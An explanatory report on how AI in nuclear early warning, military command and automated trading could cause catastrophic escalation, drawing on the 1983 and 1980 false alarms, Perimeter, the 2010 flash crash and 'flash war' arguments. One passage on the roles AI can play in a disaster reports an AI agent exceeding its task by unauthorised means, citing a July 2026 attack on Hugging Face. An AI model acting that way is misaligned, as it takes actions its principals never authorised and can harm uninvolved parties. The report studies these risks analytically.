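# How AI in military command, supply chains and communications could fail catastrophically

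## Where AI is used in command, supply and communications, and how failures grow

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, forecasting demand or summarising a document. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence and plan operations, companies use it to keep goods moving, and media platforms use it to produce and arrange what people read and watch. Most AI errors are small, and people correct them. A failure is catastrophic if it causes mass death, war between major powers, or the lasting loss of systems that millions of people depend on. No war between major powers has yet begun with an AI error, so the evidence comes from near misses, smaller accidents, simulations and disasters involving older machinery.

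### What AI does today

In military command, AI mostly narrows what a person has to look at. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the Indian Army ran 23 AI applications that merged data from drones, radars and satellites into one picture for its commanders. One model used 26 years of recorded Pakistani radio emissions to identify which unit owned a piece of equipment and where that unit had used it before. Other software, such as the Maven Smart System that American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, helps choose targets and plan strikes.

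These are decision-support systems, which sort information, rank options or recommend actions to a person who formally decides. That person's control may be only formal, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit psychologists call automation bias. An officer with ten minutes to review forty recommendations has little chance to check them properly.

In logistics, AI forecasts what customers or troops will need, places orders, plans routes and schedules repairs. The US Air Force's PANDA program, for example, predicts which aircraft parts will soon fail so that crews can replace them first. Ordering and routing software often acts without a person approving each step, because the decisions are too numerous and individually too minor to review.

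Communications is the most loosely defined of the three fields. AI writes text, makes images and video, ranks posts and search results, and summarises long material. Much of this runs on large language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text. People also use these models to analyse, plan and operate other software. In December 2025 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced GenAI.mil, a platform department staff can use to do research, format documents and analyse video. It started with Google's Gemini model, and the department later added ChatGPT and Grok.

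The newest form is the AI agent, a system that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Unlike a decision-support system, which only recommends actions, an agent carries them out.

### How a conflict grows

Escalation is a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant. Because this definition depends on what people believe, the two sides can disagree about whether a conflict has escalated. The political scientist James Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, calls the concept "fundamentally psychological".

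The best-known picture of escalation is the 44-rung ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. According to the magazine Prospect, the bottom three rungs cover diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, and rung 12 is a large conventional war. At rung 15, which Kahn named "Barely Nuclear War", somebody uses a nuclear weapon for the first time, and almost thirty further ways of using them follow. Kahn wanted to show that leaders could still stop, or climb down, well after that point. In extracts collected by the Hudson Institute, he calls the ladder a "convenient list of the many options" and adds that no path on it is inevitable. He thought the line between conventional and nuclear war mattered most. Two or three uses of nuclear weapons would wear away the belief that such use is exceptional, and he expected control to fail more readily at the second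 or third use than at the first.

The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that the ladder is "too neat". Kevin Tebbit, once the top civil servant at the British Ministry of Defence, criticised it more harshly and pointed out that Britain and France never had the weapons to go through all those stages. The image is also misleading because people climb ladders on purpose, while countries often get into larger wars without meaning to. Thomas Schelling, who had worked with Kahn at the RAND Corporation, preferred to imagine two rivals roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards the edge, where neither knows exactly when a foot will slip.

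Kahn's ladder fits deliberate escalation best, where one side knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British war economy. (It also brought the United States into the war much sooner than Berlin had expected.)

Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not expect the other to see it as escalatory. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target because the weapon suited the job. Nobody had used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and the Serb leaders saw them as a major escalation. A program that ranked weapons by accuracy and availability would probably have picked the Tomahawk too.

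Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction, a mistaken strike or an unauthorised action. On 24 August 1940 a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months.

The main reason to distinguish the kinds of escalation is that they have different remedies. A threat can deter a government that is considering whether to escalate, but not one that hasn't noticed it is escalating. That government needs to learn what its rival fears. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear orders and well-trained crews. The remedies can also conflict, because forces kept ready to deter an attack have more opportunities for accidents.

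Real crises combine these kinds of escalation. Johnson gives the example of a third party that breaks into a state's nuclear command network while posing as someone else. The state mistakes the intrusion for the start of an attack by a rival that has done nothing, and deliberately responds.

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out the inadvertent route in the most detail. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a large conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. Posen (1992) developed the argument in *Inadvertent Escalation*, using a study of the forces that faced each other in Europe in the 1980s. In his scenario, NATO aircraft destroy Soviet air-defence radars to protect NATO pilots, and NATO navies attack Soviet submarines in the Arctic, including some that carry nuclear missiles.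 Each operation makes sense as ordinary warfare, but to Soviet leaders the loss of radars and retaliatory weapons could look like the start of a nuclear first strike. They might then fire their remaining nuclear weapons before losing those too.

The problem outlasted the Soviet Union. *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, in Defense News, quotes a 2019 Pentagon report acknowledging that strikes on the command centres of China's conventional missile forces could also damage its nuclear command, and so create "use-or-lose pressures". The United States is the country most likely to carry out such strikes.

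Posen traced inadvertent escalation to three causes: measures one state takes for its own safety that frighten another, confusion in wartime, and military plans that favour attack. Johnson argues that AI could aggravate all three. Faster operations leave less time to de-escalate. A force that depends on digital information gives its enemy a reason to attack its information systems early. AI may also add rungs to Kahn's escalation ladder, or shortcuts between them, so that one government misjudges which rung the other thinks it is on. Johnson argues from theory and does not measure how large the effect would be.

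Other scholars doubt that wars start this way. Erik Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, finds few historical examples of wars that began without a decision by policymakers. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and American leaders chose not to retaliate. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel. Neither attack set off a full-scale war at the time.

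This is strong evidence against the idea that a single accident will drag unwilling governments into war. But in all of these episodes the leaders knew roughly what had happened and had time to choose restraint. If AI shortens the time for a decision, or makes an accident look like an attack, these episodes become a weaker guide to what leaders will do.

### Accidents that spread

Time to think is a kind of slack, which is central to a well-known theory of why some accidents stay small and others grow. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He looked for two conditions.

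The first condition is that the parts of a system interact in ways people do not expect. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, no single operator in such a system can immediately foresee what a given action will do. The second condition is tight coupling, which means there is too little slack to stop a fault. Once a process has started, it must finish within a certain time, and nobody can pause it, reroute it or bring in a substitute.

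Perrow's theory concerns systems that have both tight coupling and unexpected interactions. In *Normal Accidents*, he compares a dam and a university, which each have only one of these properties. A dam is tightly coupled, so engineers cannot isolate a failed part and other parts fail too, but the sequence is fairly easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions but survives them, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision a month later. Perrow expected a system with both properties to have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, though they may be rare.

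AI can make a system both more complex and more tightly coupled. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies Perrow's theory to AI, argues that using more AI components with broader roles makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so makes normal accidents more frequent. Coupling tightens because buyers of automation usually want speed, and the delays they remove sometimes gave people time to notice mistakes.

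Perrow distrusted adding safeguards because each new alarm or backup is one more part that can interact with the others. At Chernobyl in 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. An AI program that monitors another AI program may well catch errors, but it is also a second system that operators can misunderstand. Reorganising does not clearly help either. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it does the opposite.

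Some organisations run dangerous technology and manage to avoid accidents, so avoiding such systems altogether, as Perrow's argument implies, may not be the only option. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied these organisations, and *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) reviews their findings and applies them to AI. The successful organisations investigate every known failure and near miss, and they let each team member make decisions within his or her own expertise. The paper argues that the people and the AI together have to meet that standard wherever an error could be catastrophic. This is hard with a large language model, because an organisation can learn from a near miss only if somebody can find out why it happened, and the reason for a particular output is often obscure.

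A common-cause failure is the simultaneous failure of parts that people thought were independent, because they share a component, a supplier, a model or a data source. It defeats the usual defence of checking everything twice. Suppose two checks each miss one error in a hundred. If they are independent, both will miss the same error about once in 10,000 times. If both rely on the same faulty map or the same language model, both can miss the same error as often as once in a hundred times, and their matching answers will make everyone more confident. For example, if two intelligence cells put the same question to the same model, their answers are not independent.

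For the same reason, a good test score for one AI component is little evidence of the safety of the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for classification software, draws on systems safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to combinations of factors in design, operation and management. Engineers in this field distinguish an accident from a hazard, the earlier state of the system that makes the accident possible. Having one officer decide within a few minutes from a single source of data is a hazard, even when the data are correct. According to the paper, people who work on AI routinely confuse the two and so miss the chance to remove a hazard before an accident happens.

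### Three roles for AI in a disaster

AI can contribute to these chains of events by giving an answer that is wrong, or one that is correct in isolation but harmful in combination with others, which people or machines then act on. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is an example involving older computers. The stock-market crash of 2010 and a wargame of 2020 are examples involving automated systems that react to one another. Experiments in which language models play national leaders test what might happen if governments relied on the models' advice. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is also an example to whatever extent AI-assisted targeting contributed to it.

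Attackers can also use AI, and it may then do harm without malfunctioning. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the danger came from what the intruders wanted and how much the software let them do. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread across the world in 2017, contained no AI, but it shows how far an attack can travel through suppliers that its victims trust. The false reports during the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 fall under two roles, because some people set out to deceive and others relied on tools or sources that were wrong.

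An AI agent can also exceed its task by using means that no one authorised. No adversary directs it, and "error" describes its behaviour poorly because it may pursue its goal competently. The main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A similar attack on a foreign government would be classed as accidental escalation because nobody in authority intended it, but it could look deliberate to that government.

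The 1983 alarm, the 2010 crash and NotPetya did not involve AI in today's sense, but they show a mechanism at full scale, with real weapons, money or goods at stake and people who did not know the outcome. They also show what stopped the damage, or failed to. They cannot show how often an AI system would make the same mistake, or whether it would do better than the machine or person it replaced. A better program might have recognised that the 1983 alarm was false, or it might equally have made a wrong warning more convincing.

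Simulations have the opposite weakness. Researchers can test a current model in them as often as they like, but they cannot reproduce the fear of a real war. Near misses are also hard to interpret, because optimists count each one as proof that the safeguards work, pessimists count it as luck, and there are too few cases to settle who is right. Kahn, who was more confident than most that leaders could control a nuclear crisis, conceded in the Hudson Institute extracts that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong".

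## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and AI in nuclear early warning

The most often cited nuclear near miss happened on the night of 26 September 1983, though specialists still disagree about how close it came to nuclear war. Relations between Moscow and Washington were very bad. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Their newest warning system, Oko ("eye"), used satellites to watch American missile fields for the hot exhaust of a launch.

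### The night of 26 September 1983

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the alarm mainly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents. The Oko early-warning system had entered service only nine months earlier and had seven working satellites. A computer processed their signals and automatically determined whether to raise an alarm, a feature the designers were proud of.

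Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command centre near Moscow. Shortly after midnight the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes the count had reached five, and the warning changed to "missile attack". Petrov remembered having "legs of cotton". According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

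The alarm had already gone automatically to the next command centre up the chain. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But the operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, separately from the computer's analysis, and they saw no missiles. Petrov told the command centre that the alarm was false.

Petrov could not prove that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to launch a surprise attack, and that if it did, it would not begin with five missiles when it needed hundreds to prevent Soviet retaliation. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. Ground radars showed no missiles either, but they could not see beyond the horizon, so this was weak evidence in the first minutes. In 2013 Petrov told an interviewer that he had never been sure. He thought his colleagues, who had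 purely military training, would have reported an attack.

Sunlight caused the false alarm. The Sun, the satellite and the missile fields had lined up so that light reflected off high clouds towards the sensors, and the software misidentified the bright spots as rocket exhaust. Engineers later reduced the problem by checking the signals against those from a satellite in a different orbit.

In popular accounts, Petrov prevented a nuclear war single-handed. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, called the alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He believed the Soviet leaders expected an attack, had only a couple of minutes to decide, and would have retaliated if officers had told them missiles were coming.

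Podvig considers a catastrophe "extremely unlikely", because Soviet procedure put several steps between an alarm and a launch. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The top leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command" to open the channels for such an order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders gave the launch order. The Soviet Union could wait because it planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

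On this account, the worst result of a mistaken report from Petrov would have been a preliminary command. An earlier false alarm is consistent with this. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked, without telling anyone higher up. A simulated Chinese attack appeared at every command centre up to the General Staff. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody started the launch procedure.

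Podvig is convincing about what Soviet officers were supposed to do, but it is harder to know what frightened leaders would have done, since the equipment allowed them to launch on a warning alone. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false, even though every equipment check had come back clean. He probably did not save the world by himself, and he apparently never claimed to.

### How a warning reaches a leader

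Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Early warning is the first part of it. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a rocket soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so sunlight on a cloud is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Command centres compare the signals, senior officers confer, and the president decides how to respond. A missile from a Russian silo takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast can take far less.

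The American system has also produced false alarms. On 9 November 1979 a training scenario of a large Soviet attack got into the live computers at NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and appeared on screens at the main command centres as if it were real. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

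A worse failure of judgement followed in June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to test the lines. A faulty 47-cent chip began putting the digit 2 into the count. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD answered more than once that no sensor had detected anything, but the alert lasted over half an hour, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later the fault recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again.

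*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on Podvig's website, reconstructs the incident minute by minute. Officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they gave great weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists specified what to do when numbers appeared. The article concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". It also considers a case in which the screen shows an assessment by a sophisticated AI program. A call to NORAD might not help if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its assessment.

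Soviet operators may have done better partly because they trusted their equipment less. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction ordered about thirty missile-force command centres to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. Podvig counts the poor reputation of Soviet warning technology among the things that kept people safe. If AI made warning systems nearly always right, operators would have fewer reasons to doubt them and would be more likely to accept their rare mistakes.

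### Where AI comes in

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Rana Agahi, 2026) explains that American systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. Governments publish little about how much modern AI their nuclear warning systems contain. They and their suppliers publish more general information about missile warning and missile defence, which use many of the same sensors.

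The clearest recent plan is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants AI that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. Each alert must include a confidence score, the reasoning behind the alert and the sources of its data. The alerts must also work whether an analyst takes part in each decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the process is automated.

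Industry is also moving this way. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) mentions that Northrop Grumman announced a partnership in July with the AI firm Camgian to put AI into air and missile defence. Interceptors are scarce and expensive, and operators have to decide quickly which incoming missiles to use them on. That is a good reason for speed when defending a city or a base, but a much weaker one when deciding whether a nuclear war has begun.

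AI could also classify what the sensors have detected. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was a missile, and so remove false tracks. Agahi describes programs that could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or monitor the sensors for readings that suggest a fault. If a similar fault detector had covered the links between command centres, it might have caught the faulty chip in 1980.

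Another proposal is to have AI search a country's own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a series of wargames in which many of the players who could hack their opponent's NC3 did so in a crisis. The players were military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups with this access went on to launch a nuclear attack.

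### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can express Petrov's doubts mathematically. It shows that an alarm from a very good sensor can still be almost certainly false. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real warning system.

Suppose the chance of a real attack during any one watch is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks, and in a watch without an attack it raises a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. The chance that an alarm means an attack is then

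(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01, or about 1 percent.

In ten million watches there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. An officer who heard an alarm could not tell from the sound alone whether it was real.

| Warning system | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
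|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | about 9% |
| Two equally good, independent sensors, both raising the alarm | 98 | 10 | about 91% |
| Two sensors that share the same fault and always agree | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would still leave an alarm more than 90 percent likely to be false. Adding a second sensor helps far more, but if both sensors are affected by a common-cause failure, such as a mistake in one program that processes the data from both, the chance that an alarm is real drops back to 1 percent.

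Petrov could compare the computer's warning with the picture, and the officers of 1980 could compare NORAD's numbers with data from the sensors. If AI merges such sources into a single score on one screen, operators can read it more quickly, but they can no longer make that comparison unless the designers deliberately keep the separate sources in view.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 in a grave crisis, an alarm from the single sensor means about a 50 percent chance of attack. An alarm in a crisis therefore deserves more attention than one in calm times. But leaders may overestimate the chance of attack, as Soviet leaders did in 1983, and a false alarm will then seem far more believable than it should.

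### No real attacks to learn from

Most modern AI learns from examples, but nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so it has no real ones to learn from. Accuracy on past data is also a poor test, because a program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day since the first warning radar began operating, even though it could never warn of an attack.

Developers can use recordings of missile tests and space launches to teach a program what a rocket looks like, but not what the first minutes of a nuclear war look like, when an enemy may be jamming sensors, using decoys or attacking satellites. They have to simulate those conditions, and a simulation reflects its makers' beliefs about the enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it selected data that tended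 to confirm their fears. Its bias contributed to another scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

The same gap makes confidence scores hard to trust. Nobody can check a score of "90 percent confident of attack" the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. An officer may also misread the score. The sensor in the example detects 99 percent of attacks, and an officer who sees "99 percent" on a screen may take it for the chance that an attack is under way, which is 1 percent.

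### Fewer alarms and less time

The case for AI is that it could provide the reliable information and time that officers lacked in 1980 and 1983. A better filter would leave tired people fewer false alarms to judge, and faster processing would give leaders more of the half hour to think. A good system might also miss fewer real attacks, which would make a surprise strike less tempting. Schwartz and Horowitz report these arguments from other scholars and add that nearly all of those scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from the decision to use nuclear weapons.

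Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns against nuclear risks, expects AI to shorten the time for judgement instead. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial in Arms Control Today, he argues that commanders under pressure may get a list of responses from an algorithm and overlook more creative ones. He adds that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. The editorial offers no measurements, but the worry about time is reasonable, because a government that gets its warning two minutes sooner could plan to launch two minutes earlier instead of using the extra time to think.

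A country's choice depends more on its nuclear strategy than on the software. Soviet practice was to wait for explosions before retaliating, which limited the harm a false alarm could do. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 Moscow widened the wording to cover a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that this is partly meant to keep opponents guessing and that the basic procedure remains the same. The United States also keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. Better warning could make leaders more willing to use such an option, because they would believe the data.

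AI seems most useful as an extra check that works separately from the existing sensors and can alert an officer when one of them is probably faulty, and most dangerous when all the evidence has to pass through it. The nuclear powers' pledges to keep humans in control of launch decisions do not remove this danger, because the person in control may still depend on a single system for all the evidence.

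### Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union considered taking people out of the decision to retaliate altogether. Its leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order retaliation, so the country built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. It used rockets that could send launch orders directly to missile silos if the normal communication links were gone.

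The system did nothing until leaders switched it on in a crisis. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether the link to the leadership still worked. If it didn't, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether that last step required people. General Varfolomey Korobushin said in 1992 that the system, once active, would launch the missiles automatically. General Andrian Danilevich said the same year that the leadership had considered automatic triggers and rejected them as too dangerous. Podvig sides with Danilevich. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a fully automatic mode, which Moscow would have announced to its enemy when it switched the system on. But they also show that the idea lacked support and that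 the system never operated that way.

Perimeter may have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, argued that a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Perimeter relied on detecting explosions, so a false satellite warning caused by sunlight could not have triggered it. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to build an AI-based equivalent because faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond.

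Schwartz and Horowitz are concerned with a more aggressive use, which is handing the launch decision to a machine to make a threat more believable. A threat against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver sees it. Handing over the launch decision might work in the same way, because a computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless it was programmed to take them into account.

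They tested the idea on British members of parliament and on two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian warning to NATO countries not to help. The warning was either vague, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Respondents found both explicit threats more believable than the vague one and were more willing to give in to them. Each of the three studies also produced some evidence that automating the threat made it more believable or effective than having people carry it out, but the paper calls this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), written for a wider audience, omits that reservation and states that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back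 down.

The threats also had drawbacks for the side that made them. Members of the public who read the automated threat wanted more military spending and were less keen on nuclear disarmament than those who read the vague one. They also thought an accidental launch was more likely than those who read the human threat did, but the members of parliament showed no such difference. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, but they warn that a government might choose it to make its rivals fear an accidental launch.

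A survey cannot show how a cabinet would behave with real missiles pointed at its cities. A government that handed launch decisions to an automated system would also have to convince its rival that people could not override it. People would still have to build the system and switch it on, and they might have kept a way to stop it. The government could hardly prove otherwise without revealing how its nuclear command works to the country most likely to attack it.

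## Automated forces that react to each other: the 2010 market crash and a 2020 wargame

If two rivals both rely on automated systems, the systems may react to each other faster than either owner can follow. Both systems can work as designed and still produce a result that neither owner wanted. Armed forces have little experience of this, but stock markets have more. The best-documented case happened in the United States on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

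### The crash of 6 May 2010

Traders were already nervous that day about the Greek debt crisis. At 2.32 p.m. a fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that trades only electronically and whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, and it left the selling to a program. The program was set to target sales equal to 9 percent of the whole market's volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly that used up the order.

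Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to the official findings reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). This trading raised the volume, and the selling program responded to higher volume by selling more, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The economist Donald Marron blames this loop for the crash in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

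Neither kind of program had to be faulty, as some rough arithmetic shows. If each contract the selling program sold changed hands only once or twice, 9 percent of the resulting volume would be far less than the program had just sold, and its sales would have less and less effect on its later selling. But if each contract changed hands 12 times within a minute, 9 percent of that volume would be 8 percent more than the program had just sold, so its own sales would make it sell faster every minute.

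By 2:45:28 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The price of the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, with nearly all of the drop in the last four and a half minutes. Buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. In the last half second, sales of just 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, according to the exchange's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2010).

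At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

The pause covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling because few buyers were left. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2.40 levels. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell nearly 1,000 points before it partly recovered and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and stock markets introduced similar pauses, known as circuit breakers, for individual shares.

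### The argument over the cause

In their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the crash to the large automated sale and other programs' reactions to it. For *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records showing the order of all E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May and the accounts behind them. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

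They found that on a calm day these traders take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moves. That costs slower traders a little and does no other harm. In a falling market, the same practice speeds up the fall. It also raises slower dealers' cost of staying in the market, so they hold fewer contracts and can absorb less of a large sale.

Others thought the official account gave too much weight to one sale. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* partly support him. All the long-term sellers together sold about 80,000 contracts net before the pause, and the program accounted for less than half of that. Nanex, a market-data firm, suspected that some traders had flooded the exchanges with orders to slow their competitors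 down. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders he never meant to carry out. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and placing fake orders.

Both problems would be worse for an armed force. An enemy has a strong incentive to feed false signals to a system that reacts automatically. Specialists argued for years about the cause even though they had a second-by-second record of all the trades, so two hostile governments, each with only its own half of the record, are unlikely to agree within hours on who started a clash.

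### Could there be a flash war?

The best-known comparison between the crash and war comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can control it. He wrote that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that regulators can put into a market.

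Scharre described how this might come about in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. Since at least the 1980s, warships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a person to respond. He expects machines to take over more of the fighting, possibly over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side are reacting to one another and commanders can only adjust general instructions. Armed forces may reluctantly accept this because a side that waits for human approval could lose to one whose machines make worse decisions faster.

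He also thinks soldiers can follow vague orders that a machine might not handle well. For example, an officer in a crisis may have orders that allow him to use force to defend himself but forbid him to start a war. Those orders leave a lot to his judgement, which governments depend on when they send forces close to an enemy.

Every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could end the crash by stopping all the traders at once, so no trader gained or lost an advantage by stopping. No authority can stop two armies in this way. As Scharre puts it, "There's no rough way to call timeout." Either government could halt its own machines but would fear that the other side would carry on. A crisis hotline lets leaders talk but doesn't stop the weapons in the meantime.

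Markets also correct themselves in ways that wars do not. A falling price eventually attracts buyers who think they have found a bargain, and exchanges can cancel trades, whereas an attack that sinks a ship can't be undone.

Most fighting is far slower than trading, which makes war safer in this respect. Missiles take minutes to arrive, ships take hours to move, and both sides run out of ammunition. Cyberattacks and electronic jamming come closest to market speed. Junichi Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in 2020, thinks that defenders against these attacks will have to let machines respond on their own because a human decision would come too late.

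The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania nonetheless proposes circuit breakers for military AI. A government could design its own systems to stop after a set number of engagements or a sudden rise in intensity. This would be much weaker than the exchange's pause because it would apply to only one side, but it could still help.

### A simple model of action and reaction

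In this illustrative model, two forces take turns, and each answers the other's last move at *k* times its strength. Nobody has measured the model's numbers in a real conflict. If the first move has a strength of 1, the strength after *n* replies is *k*ⁿ.

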